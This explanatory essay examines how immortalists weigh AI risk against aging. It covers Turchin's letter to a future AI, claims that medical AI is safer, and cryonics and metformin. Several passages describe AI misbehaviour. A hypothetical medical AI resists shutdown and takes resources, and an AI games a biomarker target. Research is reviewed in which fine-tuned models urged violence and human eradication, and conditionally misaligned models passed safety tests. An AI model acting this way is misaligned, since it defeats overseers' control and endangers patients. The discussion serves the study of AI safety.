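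How much more an immortalist has to lose depends on how one values distant years. Turchin and colleagues describe an investor who measures success in dollar-years, the money he owns multiplied by the time he owns it. If he could live forever, he would lose an infinite amount by dying. They say the same is true of almost anyone, because whatever people want, they stop getting it when they die. But a one percent chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 50 percent chance, so an immortalist who took this literally would have no reason to prefer the safer AI.

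Discounting the future avoids the problem but removes most of the extra stake. Turchin and colleagues cite a study in which people discounted money by 17 percent a year. At that rate, an endless life is worth only 5.9 years of life now, and ten more years are worth 4.7. They reply that people discount so steeply because they expect to die, so the rate would not apply to an immortal. But expecting to die can explain only a small part of the rate, since a forty-year-old's risk of dying within the year is a fraction of one percent. The argument from greater stakes works best on someone who cares about the year 2500 nearly as much as about next year, as many immortalists say they do.

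The value of delaying AI to make it safer depends on a person's age as much as on their patience. Only people still alive when a cure for aging arrives can gain the thousands of years at stake, and Turchin concedes in his 2019 guide that older people have only a small chance of living that long. If a man of eighty has a 5 percent chance of living until superintelligence arrives, and it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, his chance of a good outcome is 4 percent. A delay that raised the chance of safety to 95 percent but halved his chance of living until then would reduce this to 2.4 percent. If the same delay cut a thirty-year-old woman's chance of living until then only from 95 to 90 percent, her chance of a good outcome would rise from 76 to 85.5 percent.

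Both of them would like superintelligence to be safe, but only she should want it later. A man who is sure to die of old age before it arrives has no selfish stake in the question, unless he has arranged to be frozen. This is also why Batin and Turchin could warn about extinction and still call for speed. They thought delay would not make superintelligence any safer, and the argument from self-interest does not show whether they were right.

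### Whether immortalists should work on extinction first

In *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, an essay from around 2004, the American transhumanist Michael Anissimov drew a firmer conclusion than the Russians did. He measures the value of a life in "utiles", assigning six million to an ordinary life of eighty years and about 750 million to the 10,000-year life that cryonics might make possible. He calculates that even if cryonics has only a one in ten thousand chance of working, signing up is worth 74,400 utiles, well above the cost of the insurance. He then multiplies the benefits across billions of people to argue for aging research.

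He then adds that every attempt to extend life, including cryonics, is useless if humanity destroys itself first. He lists four main threats for the next thirty years, in rising order of probability and severity: engineered viruses, nuclear war, nanotechnology and a superintelligence indifferent to people. He argues that immortalists should therefore put their money into preventing these threats, because economic and social pressure will produce life extension anyway.

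Anissimov's numbers support this for a utilitarian. He imagines a million dollars lowering the chance of disaster by one in a million, and a future with quadrillions of lives. With even one quadrillion, the donation would save a billion lives in expectation. The selfish case is much weaker. Raising the donor's chance of living 11,900 years by one in a million adds about four days to their life expectancy, and a million dollars of good medical care would probably add more. Anissimov acknowledges this difficulty, which he calls a "loafer problem", in which everyone waits for somebody else to prevent the disaster.

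He was also too confident that life extension would progress on its own. Turchin and colleagues estimate that people spend $200 billion a year on unproven anti-aging products, while fundamental research on aging received about $100 million in 2015. So there is demand, but very little of the money goes to research.

The Russians gave prevention a smaller place. The plan for personal survival in *Futurology* lists preventing global risks as its sixth step. Turchin later wrote that an "immortality warrior", his name for someone whose main goal is to live indefinitely, should care about such risks because they would end any chance of success. He also recognised the loafer problem, warning that the whole project fails if everyone looks after only their own survival. Yet the same guide starts from the assumption that humanity is already making every effort needed to prevent catastrophe, and most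 of it covers diet, drugs, nanorobots and other ways to keep one person alive.

Extinction would also take away the chance of revival for people who are already dead. Frozen patients need somebody to refill the liquid nitrogen and later revive them, and a digital record of a person needs an AI that can turn it back into that person. Turchin says that all of his main survival plans end with a friendly superintelligence. The one exception he offers is that aliens might visit the empty Earth and resurrect its inhabitants, which he lists among ideas of very low probability.

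He also worries that an AI could be friendly to humanity and still not bring back the dead. He reasons that a friendly AI would probably combine the wishes of all people, and few people want the dead back. Some utilitarians would even prefer it to create new, happier people with fewer resources. An immortalist who died could therefore lose any chance of resurrection even if alignment succeeded.

### Fates worse than death

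A hostile or indifferent AI might also keep people alive in misery, which could be worse than death. Immortalists are unusually exposed to this danger because a careless statement of their own goal could cause it. An AI instructed to prevent death by any means could fulfill that instruction by keeping a billion people unconscious on life support, or awake and in pain.

Turchin knew that endless survival could be terrible. His guide discusses "quantum immortality", the speculation that the universe constantly branches, so everyone always survives in some branch and never experiences their own death. He finds nothing good in it, because the survivor would probably be immensely old, very ill and barely conscious.

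He and his co-authors were less worried in their 2018 article. They answer the fear of endless boredom by saying that people could still end their lives voluntarily. They also reject the view that torture is worse than death, citing research that suffering becomes unbearable only when it comes with hopelessness. Neither answer helps someone whom an AI will not allow to die, because that person cannot escape and has every reason to despair. The article also gives possible "eternal torture" in an afterlife as one reason to avoid death, so he and his co-authors do accept that some kinds of existence are worse than none.

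Most badly aligned AIs would probably have no reason to keep people alive in misery. For an AI computing pi, prisoners would use up resources it could use to compute more digits. This outcome is therefore much less likely than extinction, but it counts for more because the misery could last as long as the extended life. If one year of agony cancels ten good years, a 1 percent chance of an endless bad life cancels a 10 percent chance of an equally long good one. This gives even an eighty-year-old a reason to be careful about AI that might arrive within his lifetime.

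### A letter to the machine

In November 2017 Turchin tried to improve humanity's odds if alignment failed by addressing a future AI directly, in *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017), and telling it that exterminating humanity was not in its interest. He entered the text for a prize in alignment research and kept revising it. In a later version, Turchin (2021) called it "the last level of our defense", useful only if everything else has failed. He also forecast that AI able to understand simple language would appear between 2022 and 2024, which it did, and doubted that a proven theory of AI safety would be ready in time.

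The intended reader is a "Young AI", more capable than people but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful. Turchin assumed that such a system would read everything people had written about AI. Much of this writing worried him because it describes in detail how an AI might escape its owners and seize power, and a young system might take this as advice. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, so the training data of some models probably now includes his letter, though that does not mean they act on it.

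The letter makes about forty arguments of five kinds:

- Cooperating with people, and letting them switch it off, helps the AI reach whatever goal it has.
- The AI may be inside a simulation whose makers are testing how it treats people.
- Certain philosophical problems might halt an AI that ignores the first two kinds of argument.
- Humans, AIs and perhaps aliens all gain from a general agreement to preserve the minds that came before them.
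- Living people are more useful to the AI than the atoms in their bodies.

The simulation argument builds on a promise Rolf Nelson made in 2007. If people ever built a friendly AI, Nelson would ask it to run copies of possible hostile AIs in simulated worlds and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could not then be sure that it was not one of the copies, so sparing people would be safer. Doing so would take few of its resources. Turchin suggests that it use a millionth of them for human welfare, which for an AI controlling a galaxy would still be the energy of 100,000 stars.

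Turchin recognises that many of these arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward is supposed to settle what to do. One objection is that an AI could ignore tiny chances, and another is that it could imagine equally unlikely rewards for killing everyone. Turchin replies to the first that the chance of being in a simulation is not tiny, and may be above one half. He replies to the second that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later, whereas killing them is irreversible.

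The second reply works only if waiting is safe for the AI. People might switch it off or build a rival, most easily while it was still young. The letter is therefore least convincing to a young AI, the reader it addresses. The argument about atoms has a similar gap. All human bodies together make up about a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving them alone. But living people also need land, air and sunlight, which the machine computing pi could use.

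A reader of the first version objected that Turchin obviously wanted to survive, so an AI should discount whatever he said. Turchin answered that desperation does not weaken an offer. If he promises ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep the promise. The reader replied that Turchin might be lying. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler doubted that a simulation would give an AI any reason for mercy. An AI that concluded people were only code might see even less reason to spare them.

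Turchin estimated that publishing the letter raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1 percent. That is ten thousand times the improvement Anissimov hoped to get for a million dollars, even though the letter was free and a hostile AI has several good reasons to ignore it. Even a tiny fraction of that improvement would justify writing the letter, provided that it does no harm.

Turchin's plea to AI might do some harm. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a similar plea on the forum LessWrong, feared that such arguments could replace the risk of extinction with the risk of lives not worth living. The arguments give an AI reasons to keep people in existence, as workers or as material for simulations, but no reason to make them happy. Turchin does ask for more than bare survival, but an AI could accept his arguments about people's usefulness and ignore that request.

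Even if the letter persuades an AI to spare humanity, it may not save a particular immortalist. A reply to the LessWrong plea, also titled *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, concedes that some of the reasons for keeping humans are valid but points out that they do not require keeping nearly as many as are alive now. Turchin partly prepared for this by asking the AI to preserve data about people and, if it must kill them, to do so reversibly. Without such measures, if the AI kept 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, an immortalist would have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

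## Whether AI built for medicine would be safer

When Turchin summarised the 2017 article by Batin and colleagues for effective altruists, he described two camps among transhumanists and rationalists. One wanted to invest in life extension, and the other wanted to build an aligned AI that would solve every remaining problem, including death. He saw "no contradiction" between them and gave three reasons. Narrow AI would help researchers add several years to people's lives, so tens of millions more would live to see superintelligence. People could also have themselves frozen or record data about themselves for a future superintelligence to use. Finally, AI developed for medicine would probably be safer than other AI.

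The first two reasons show that one person can sensibly support both causes. They do not settle whether superintelligence should come sooner or later, and keeping more people alive until it arrives does not address the worry that it may kill everyone. The third reason does address that worry, because if it is correct, spending on medical AI would both lengthen lives and make superintelligence safer.

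### From a health assistant to the Upgrade Net

Batin and colleagues write that medical AI is meant to preserve lives, while military AI is generally meant to destroy them. On this argument, an AI built for medicine should do less harm if it keeps its makers' values.

They quote Elon Musk's warning that people must merge with machines or become irrelevant, and think the best way to do so is through a personal AI health assistant built into the body and brain. Musk's company Neuralink planned to begin with simple devices for depression and other mental illnesses. Similar devices might control emotions well enough to prevent suicide or road rage. Engineers could use what they learned to make healthy people more capable, and later connect those people to each other.

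Batin and colleagues also propose a route of their own, which they call the Upgrade Net:

1. People who want to fight aging form patient organisations, which work as social networks. Members share information, run trials, raise money and campaign. The example they cite is Open Longevity, the foundation's successor project.
2. Members link their brains directly in a "neuroweb", an idea for which they cite Pavel Luksha. An AI "firewall" lets each person control what the others can read, and an AI "dispatcher" keeps track of the conversation.
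3. Each member gets an AGI assistant, connected to the brain, that serves as an extra layer of it.
4. The boundary between brain and computer disappears. Human minds and superintelligence form one system, with backups that make its members practically immortal. They keep as much independence as they want.

Batin and Turchin had already favoured merging people into one intelligence in their earlier *Futurology*, and the plan developed that idea. In the article, the network would also protect everyone else by acting as a "global police force" that looks for terrorists and stops other people from creating dangerous AI. Batin and colleagues expected it to be safe because it would have the values of its human members.

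### How strong the claim was

The article's abstract exists in two versions. On the journal's page, Batin and colleagues "conclude" that a superintelligence based on medical AI is "intrinsically safer" than, say, a military one. On PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, they only "suggest" that it "could be safer". The PhilArchive text cites several works missing from the journal's list, including a newspaper article they looked up in mid-November 2017, so it may be the later version, which would mean they became more cautious.

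They had good reason to, because an intrinsically safer AI would be safer however carelessly people built it, and nothing in the article supports that claim about medical AI. They hedge the safety argument throughout with "if" and "may", and they raise two objections to it themselves.

One risk is that medical AI could lead to neuromorphic AI, which imitates the workings of the brain and which Bostrom considers dangerous. Developing implants and ways to copy minds onto computers would teach engineers how the brain learns and plans. They could use part of this knowledge long before they could copy a whole person, so they might build a machine with human cleverness but no human concern for others.

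The other objection is that medical AI may be under less control than military AI and could start improving itself without limit. An army guards its weapons and has an obvious interest in keeping them from turning on it. Medical AI would run on millions of phones and in millions of homes, supplied by competing companies. Medical regulators require trials, which is a real advantage, but a trial of whether a program helps patients with heart disease does not test what the program would do if it could take over the hospital.

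In a comment on Turchin's summary, one of the co-authors made the broader claim that AGI growing out of narrow medical AI would probably be safer than AGI from a military, another government agency, a private company or an open project. But medical AI and private companies don't seem to be separate alternatives, because most of the medical AI that Batin and colleagues describe came from private companies, including Google, IBM and many of the 106 healthcare AI startups they counted in 2016.

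### Whether a medical AI would care about patients

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Batin and colleagues write that medical AI may be safer than military AI if this thesis has exceptions. But exceptions would do little to support their claim, because the thesis already allows for a superintelligence whose only goal is human health. It only rules out that intelligence alone would give a system this goal. If great intelligence did lead to kindness, a military AI would become kind too, and it would not matter who built the first superintelligence.

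The argument works only if a system's makers can reliably give it their goal and keep that goal in place while the system becomes far more intelligent. This is the alignment problem, and it is just as hard for a company that makes medicines.

A company that wants to cure aging has to give its AI a measurable target, such as a biomarker. An AI rewarded for improving a blood test might find a drug that changes the result without helping the patient, much as dyeing grey hair doesn't make anyone younger. This could happen even if the AI's makers sincerely cared about preserving life.

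Even an AI whose goal really was to keep patients alive could be dangerous. Like the machine computing pi, it would have reasons to resist shutdown and take other people's resources. But it could argue more persuasively against being shut down, because patients might die while it was off.

Medical AI would also have unusual access to people's bodies. The robot physician in the article constantly monitors a patient, chooses the best combination of drugs, has them delivered and tells the patient when to take them. Nanorobots that replace cells, which would come at a later stage, would have even more access. If a system with this much access went wrong, it could kill people more easily than many weapons could.

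Curing people and harming them require largely the same knowledge. Batin and colleagues mention ToxCast, a large American programme that uses machine learning to predict which chemicals are toxic. Predictions that help a drug company discard the worst poisons could also help a murderer choose one. Likewise, an AI that understood aging well enough to stop it could probably work out how to speed it up. A medical purpose limits what honest owners ask of an AI, but it does not protect against someone who steals a copy, or against the AI itself if its goals are wrong.

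### Whether people would control the network

The Upgrade Net avoids some of these problems by putting people inside the superintelligence. Turchin wrote in his summary that the human mind would direct the AI's goals from within. This works only if the network exists before somebody builds a superintelligence without it.

Batin and colleagues expected brain-computer interfaces to contribute most when AI came close to human level, but they also report Bostrom's view that the era of human-level AI will be brief, so there may not be time for them to help. Implants need surgery and years of trials, while a company can release new software to millions of people in a day. In 2026 the most capable AI runs in data centres, and nobody has built a network of linked minds that could police it.

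If the network came first anyway, its AI would decide what reached each member, remind them of what they had said and do a growing share of their thinking. If it eventually did 99.9 percent of the thinking, the members might have little influence on the result. An implant that can stop someone from feeling road rage can change what they want, so its designers, or the AI that runs it, could also shape the values that were supposed to keep the network safe.

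Human values are not reliably safe either. If one person in ten thousand would misuse a superintelligence, a network of a million people would contain a hundred such people. Members would join because they wanted to live a very long time, which does not show that they would treat outsiders well. They might see any rival AI as a threat to their immortality, and they would have the power to act on that belief.

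The policing role also undermines the first step of the argument, that medical AI would be safer than military AI because its purpose is to heal. A network that spies on the whole world and forcibly stops its rivals is doing the work of an army, so by the time it became powerful enough to protect humanity, it would no longer be purely medical.

Batin and colleagues add that AI based on uploads, human minds copied onto computers, may be less likely to improve itself quickly because its structure is complex and opaque. This is plausible for changes that require understanding a mind's design. But an upload's owner could run it faster or make a thousand copies without understanding how it works. Today's language models are also largely opaque, yet companies have improved them very quickly.

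### Training models on bad medical advice

Medical researchers now do much of their work with general-purpose language models. Developers who want a specialised model usually fine-tune a general one, training it a little further on examples from one field. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) call this standard practice in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and one of their examples is a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests. A hospital could start from the same model. The two systems would then share nearly all their training, though in 2017 it was natural to imagine medical and military AI as separate systems.

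Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on other subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about things other than programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

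In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice would have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they also generated separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. An obviously wrong health answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and gave every copy the same 44 prompts on a wide range of subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical.

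The model became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. A copy trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The health data caused misalignment even when only a quarter of the answers were wrong (1,500 subtly wrong answers mixed with 4,500 correct ones).

These results give some support to the first step of the 2017 argument. Batin and colleagues assumed that the values behind an AI's medical work would carry over to the rest of its behaviour, and something like this does happen in language models. But medicine gave no special protection. Bad health advice did about as much damage as bad advice in other fields, and the effect depended on the quality of the answers.

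Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 short training steps, only 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. This is probably the best evidence that good medical training can improve an AI's general behaviour. However, retraining on secure code worked slightly better, leaving 0.1 percent misaligned. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely than the one retrained on secure code to keep writing insecure code, so the medical training had not fully removed the original fault.

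To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and compared these features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they selected the thousand whose activity had risen most, then strengthened or weakened them to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. The feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect, and it is most active in passages that quote morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. They think the model learns many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also do other bad things.

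If this is right, training a model to answer like a conscientious doctor might make it more conscientious in general. But researchers still dispute the explanation, and a persona learned from human writing may not persist in a system far more intelligent than any human.

Domingues and colleagues compared good and bad training on a larger scale, using eight openly available models and thirteen sets of harmful training data, one of them medical. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items from the field in which they had trained each model, so bad medical advice from a medically trained model did not count. If r is how often a model misbehaved before training and r′ how often it did afterwards, the change is

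Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. A model whose rate of misbehavior rose from 10 percent to 55 percent would score 0.5. The average score after harmful training was 0.233. For comparison, the researchers trained the models on good answers, nearly always to the same questions, and the average was −0.023, which means the models behaved very slightly better. This average covers all the fields, so it is not evidence that medicine has a special benefit.

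Scores differed greatly between models. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, but it lost some of its general ability, which may explain part of the change. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models, scored 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method reached only part of that model's unusual design, so its low score may not reflect better values.

Developers who understand the effect can often avoid it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both runs of the experiment. In most cases the misalignment appeared after the model had learned nearly all of the task, so stopping the training early prevented it. When they repeated the test with medical data, stopping early kept the model from becoming generally untruthful in 67 percent of cases, but the medical task and the misalignment were harder to separate than with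 code.

The two misaligned models were also the only ones with both more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and ordinary training as an assistant. Across all the models, larger ones tended to be more susceptible, and the correlation was stronger with medical data. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. If larger models are in fact more susceptible, that is a problem for a plan that ends with a medical superintelligence.

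All these researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers, and their tests mostly measure what a model writes in reply to a prompt. The results show that training an AI on medicine does not make it safe, because such training can produce either a helpful model or a malicious one. They do not show that a carefully trained medical AI would turn against people, or that any of these models had a lasting goal of its own.

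Good medical data is hard to get. Batin and colleagues cite a finding that second opinions differed from the first diagnosis in 88 percent of cases, though they caution that patients probably seek one mainly when the diagnosis is uncertain. They also warn that life-extension studies are especially prone to fraud, because people will pay for youth and the results are hard to measure. An AI trained to fight aging would therefore learn from some of the least reliable research in medicine. Honest mistakes in the training data may do less harm than answers written to be wrong, but developers would need to check whether this is true.

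Mixing bad data with ordinary conversation seems to help prevent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on data that was half ordinary chat and half harmful material, which was either bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Neither of the two models trained on medical advice became significantly misaligned. Only one of the six did, a model trained on financial advice that gave bad answers 18 percent of the time.

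However, such a mixture may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models looked well behaved on standard tests, even when much of the data was insecure code. The misalignment returned when an added instruction made the conversation look like a coding task, and it was worse in models trained on more insecure code. If medical data works the same way, a model could pass every general safety test and still be dangerous when talking to a patient.

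## Anti-aging drugs, cryonics and digital records as ways to afford a delay

Training an AI on medicine does not make it safe, so an immortalist may still want alignment researchers to have more time. But people die during the delay. People who can wait longer, because they age more slowly or have arranged to be frozen, have less reason to rush AI. An immortalist could therefore fight aging and also favour slower AI development.

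Turchin and his co-authors described in detail how anti-aging drugs, cryonics and digital records could help people survive the wait. Most of the people who openly argued that these methods would also make AI safer came from outside the foundation.

### Turchin's four plans

In his 2019 guide, Turchin arranges the ways to survive as a series of plans, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. He models this on the safety systems of a nuclear power station, where emergency shutdown rods back up the ordinary control rods and a containment building backs up both. Nobody knows when a plan will fail, so a person has to prepare all of them in advance.

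Plan A is to stay alive until advanced AI arrives, mainly by fighting aging. It has seven steps, starting with drugs that slow aging a little and moving through rejuvenation and artificial bodies to copying a mind onto a computer. Turchin thinks the methods available in 2019 could add ten to twenty years at most. He estimates a 90 percent chance of radical life extension by 2100, deliberately leaving out the possibility that a self-improving AI achieves it in 2030 or 2050.

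Plan B is cryonics, for people who die too early. Turchin estimates its chance of success at around 10 percent. By his count, only about 250 people were in storage, at two facilities in the United States and one in Russia.

Plan C is digital immortality. Turchin recommends recording one's conversations and spending one to three months on memoirs, art, psychological tests and brain recordings. The best information about a person is unique, matters to that person and helps to predict what he or she would do. A bank card's PIN, for example, is unique but isn't part of anyone's personality. Digital immortality is the cheapest plan, since an old and poor person can start with pen and paper. Turchin admits that nobody knows whether someone reconstructed from these records would be the same person.

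Plan D, quantum immortality, requires no effort. It is the hope that some copy of each person always survives in a very large or constantly branching universe. Turchin found nothing good in this kind of immortality, but he thinks cryonics would improve the survivors' prospects. If a person is frozen, the branches where he has been revived far outnumber those where he is still barely alive at an enormous age.

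Plans A, B and C all end with a friendly superintelligence, but plan A depends on it least. Without one, human researchers using ordinary software might still stop aging, and a body that no longer aged could last for thousands of years. Under plan B, cryonics, somebody has to repair the frozen brain, which Turchin expects to take both advanced AI and nanotechnology. The digital records of plan C are useless without an AI that can rebuild a mind from them and whose goals include doing so. Plan D needs no AI built by humans, although some versions of it rely on whoever might be running our world as a simulation.

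People who rely on cryonics or digital records therefore care a great deal about whether superintelligence is benevolent and much less about when it comes. For the eighty-year-old man in the earlier example, a delay that made AI safer reduced the chance of a good outcome from 4 to 2.4 percent. If he signs up for cryonics, and a safe superintelligence that arrives after his death has a 10 percent chance of reviving him, his chance of a good outcome becomes 11.6 percent with or without the delay. If the chance of revival is 25 percent, the delay raises his chance of a good outcome from 23 to 25.5 percent.

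According to the Cryonics Society, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston cites surveys in which doctors gave a median chance of 25 percent that revival would eventually work, and neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40 percent that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain. These are opinions about something nobody has done, and the brain of someone who dies alone at home may not be well preserved.

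A delay also carries risks for frozen people. Turchin warns that cryonics companies will probably fail if new customers stop coming. Cryonics is illegal in France and Germany, and KrioRus stores bodies under the label of a research project. If a company had a 1 percent chance each year of losing its patients, a ten-year delay would reduce their chances of revival by about a tenth. That is a real loss, but the risk is lower than for living men of eighty, most of whom die within ten years. Extinction would end the chances of both groups, since a superintelligence that takes apart farms and houses for its own purposes, as *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* imagines, would be very unlikely to leave a vault of frozen bodies intact.

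### A life for 24 cents

A year before the guide, Turchin and colleagues, who included Batin and Egorova, tried to put a price on plan A. They wanted effective altruists to pay for a clinical trial of metformin. For comparison they used malaria nets, which by their figures save a life for about $1,500. Their model has five steps:

1. A cure for aging suddenly appears in 2100, and everyone alive at that moment can live as long as they like.
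2. Five billion people are born in 2020 with a life expectancy of 80 years, so half of them, 2.5 billion, are alive in 2100. Another 7.5 billion people bring the population to 10 billion.
3. Metformin, taken from early life, adds one year to life expectancy, which is equivalent to cutting mortality by 10 percent.
4. Ten percent more of the older cohort therefore reach 2100, or 0.1 × 2.5 billion = 250 million people.
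5. The trial costs $60 million, which comes to $0.24 for each of them.

Nobody expects five billion births in a single year. The group explained that these births stand for births spread over the whole century.

The fourth step is wrong because cutting mortality by 10 percent does not produce 10 percent more survivors. If half of a generation normally reaches eighty, a 10 percent cut in death rates at every age raises that share to 53.6 percent (0.5 to the power of 0.9). That is about 180 million extra survivors, at a cost of 33 cents each.

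The draft is also inconsistent. In the abstract, the 250 million survivors come from three added years of life, but in the model they come from one. By the model's method, three years would save 750 million people at 8 cents each. The draft also gives two figures for the lives lost by starting the trial a year late. Turchin and colleagues assume each lost year removes an eightieth of the benefit, and 250 million divided by 80 gives their first figure, 3.12 million. The figure in the next paragraph is "almost 10 million", which fits 750 million divided by 80. They probably changed the drug's effect from three years to one and missed some of the old numbers. They also call the trial 10,000 times cheaper than malaria nets, but $1,500 is only about 6,000 times 24 cents.

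This could still be a bargain even with errors of that size. Commenters raised more serious objections on the forum where the group had posted the draft of *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*. They pointed out that about 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and that most of the world might not take metformin, since few people take vitamin D for its supposed effect on aging. One commenter calculated that supplying five billion people with pills for eighty years, at two cents a day each, would cost about $3 trillion, or $12,000 for each of the 250 million lives.

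The group replied that metformin had already passed safety trials for other conditions, that insurers might pay people to take it, and that their model gave only an order of magnitude. A critic guessed that they had overestimated the trial's cost-effectiveness by a factor of perhaps several thousand, which would still make it about as cost-effective as malaria nets. The objection about pills is weaker than it looks, because everyone who takes them for life gets an extra year for under $600, including those who die before 2100. But the extra survivors also depend on that spending, and the 24-cent figure is calculated as if the donors who paid for the trial had saved them alone.

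The assumption that matters most for AI is that the date of the cure stays fixed. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a late metformin trial does not delay medical AI. If the cure itself came a year late, everyone would be a year older when it arrived, which would cancel the whole benefit of a drug that adds one year of life. Delaying the trial by a year loses only an eightieth of that benefit, so it does as much harm as delaying the cure by four and a half days. Anyone who believes the model and can change the date of superintelligence even slightly should therefore consider that date before metformin.

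By the same reasoning, if a drug adds one year of life, as many of the people who took it would be alive in 2101 as would have been alive in 2100 without it. Society could use that year for alignment research without losing anyone it would otherwise have saved. If metformin adds three years, the delay could last three years.

However, the model assumes that people start taking the drug early in life, and Turchin and colleagues report that it has less effect when people start later. A seventy-year-old woman would gain less than a year. The draft's main proposal would therefore help older people least, although they have more reason than young people to want AI soon.

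### Metformin in 2026

The trial is called TAME, for Targeting Aging with Metformin. In 2017 it had about half of the $65 million it was expected to cost. According to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, the trial's leader, the geroscientist Nir Barzilai, had persuaded the American drug regulator to accept the design by 2019 and had found much of the money, but was still looking for the rest. In August 2026 the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), which leads the fundraising, was still appealing for donors to help launch the trial on its official page, *The TAME Trial*. By the draft's lower figure, eight years of delay have already deprived 25 million people of their chance of reaching the cure, or nearly 80 million by the higher figure.

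If donors fund the study, researchers at 14 institutions will follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to test whether metformin delays heart disease, cancer, dementia and other age-related diseases. Even a clear success would not confirm the model's estimate, which is for the lifespan of people who start taking the drug young. AFAR also hopes that regulators will accept aging as a condition that a drug can treat. Turchin and colleagues thought this precedent might matter more than metformin itself, since companies could then test better drugs the same way.

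In 2018 their best evidence from humans was a review of earlier studies that found diabetics on metformin had 7 percent lower mortality than people without diabetes. One forum commenter suggested an explanation unrelated to aging, which was that doctors tend to move the sickest diabetics to other drugs, so the patients who stay on metformin are unusually healthy.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and a long one now has results. The Diabetes Prevention Program assigned participants to metformin, a placebo or lifestyle changes. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on 1,173 of them after about two decades. The metformin group had accumulated about as much chronic disease as the placebo group, while the lifestyle group had accumulated less. This is a serious disappointment, because a drug that slowed aging in general should have reduced the total.

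*Metformin and Dementia Risk* (Aiken, 2026) reports better results for the brain. In a 22-year follow-up of a diabetes prevention trial, probably the same one, metformin was linked to a lower risk of dementia and better memory scores. Both findings could be true if metformin protects the brain without slowing aging elsewhere. An immortalist would value that, since Turchin advises people to protect their brains first, but it would not add the years of life the model requires.

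Specialists still disagree about whether metformin is a geroprotector. In the interview *Nir Barzilai*, Barzilai responded to a review that doubted it was one by maintaining that positive evidence was mounting. *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026), a review in Aging-US, is more favorable, but it also says that researchers have yet to identify the people in whom metformin meaningfully delays decline, or the outcomes that would show it. Eight years after the draft, one added year of life for everybody is still a guess, and three years looks optimistic.

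### Longer lives as a way to make AI safer

In the last part of their draft, Turchin and colleagues say that fighting aging and preventing extinction are complementary. One of their reasons is that AI safety researchers will grow old before they finish their work. They also suggest that elderly dictators might turn from fighting wars to paying for longevity research.

Turchin and colleagues consider only biological ways in which the two aims might conflict. Some treatments for aging would use artificial viruses to carry new genes into the body, and such a virus could get out of control. As these viruses become cheaper to make, amateurs could experiment on themselves and terrorists could build weapons. Turchin and colleagues argue that professional laboratories can keep the danger small, and that simple chemical drugs such as metformin do not pose it.

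This passage does not mention the speed of AI, the most obvious conflict between the two aims. The issue cannot have been overlooked entirely, because the same draft earlier cites Bostrom on the enormous loss from even a small delay of beneficial AI. Perhaps it seemed unnecessary to discuss in an article about cheap pills. Turchin came closer to the subject in his 2019 guide, which names three ways to speed up technology: superhuman AI, a great deal of money and wartime urgency. He calls the pursuit of superhuman AI dangerous and thinks money is the most practical choice for life extension. In effect, he prefers the slower, safer route to curing aging, but he does not argue there that progress against aging would make other people more patient about AI.

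In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) proposes that hopelessness about aging makes people tolerate more risk from AI, and that believable progress against aging would make them tolerate less. He has often heard people reason that AI might kill them but aging certainly will. He thinks they would lose a strong motive for cutting corners if biotechnology offered another way to escape aging.

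Wood is executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, and he ends by asking for donations to its experiments on mice. The foundation wants to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary 18-month-old mice, which would normally live to about 30 months. The human equivalent would be people of fifty living to 110 on average instead of 80. Its first project combined four treatments between 2023 and 2025. The benefits added up but fell short of the goal. The next project will combine eight treatments, and a pilot phase was under way in February 2026. Wood hopes for success by the end of 2030, and for treatments by 2035 that make people over sixty at least five years younger biologically.

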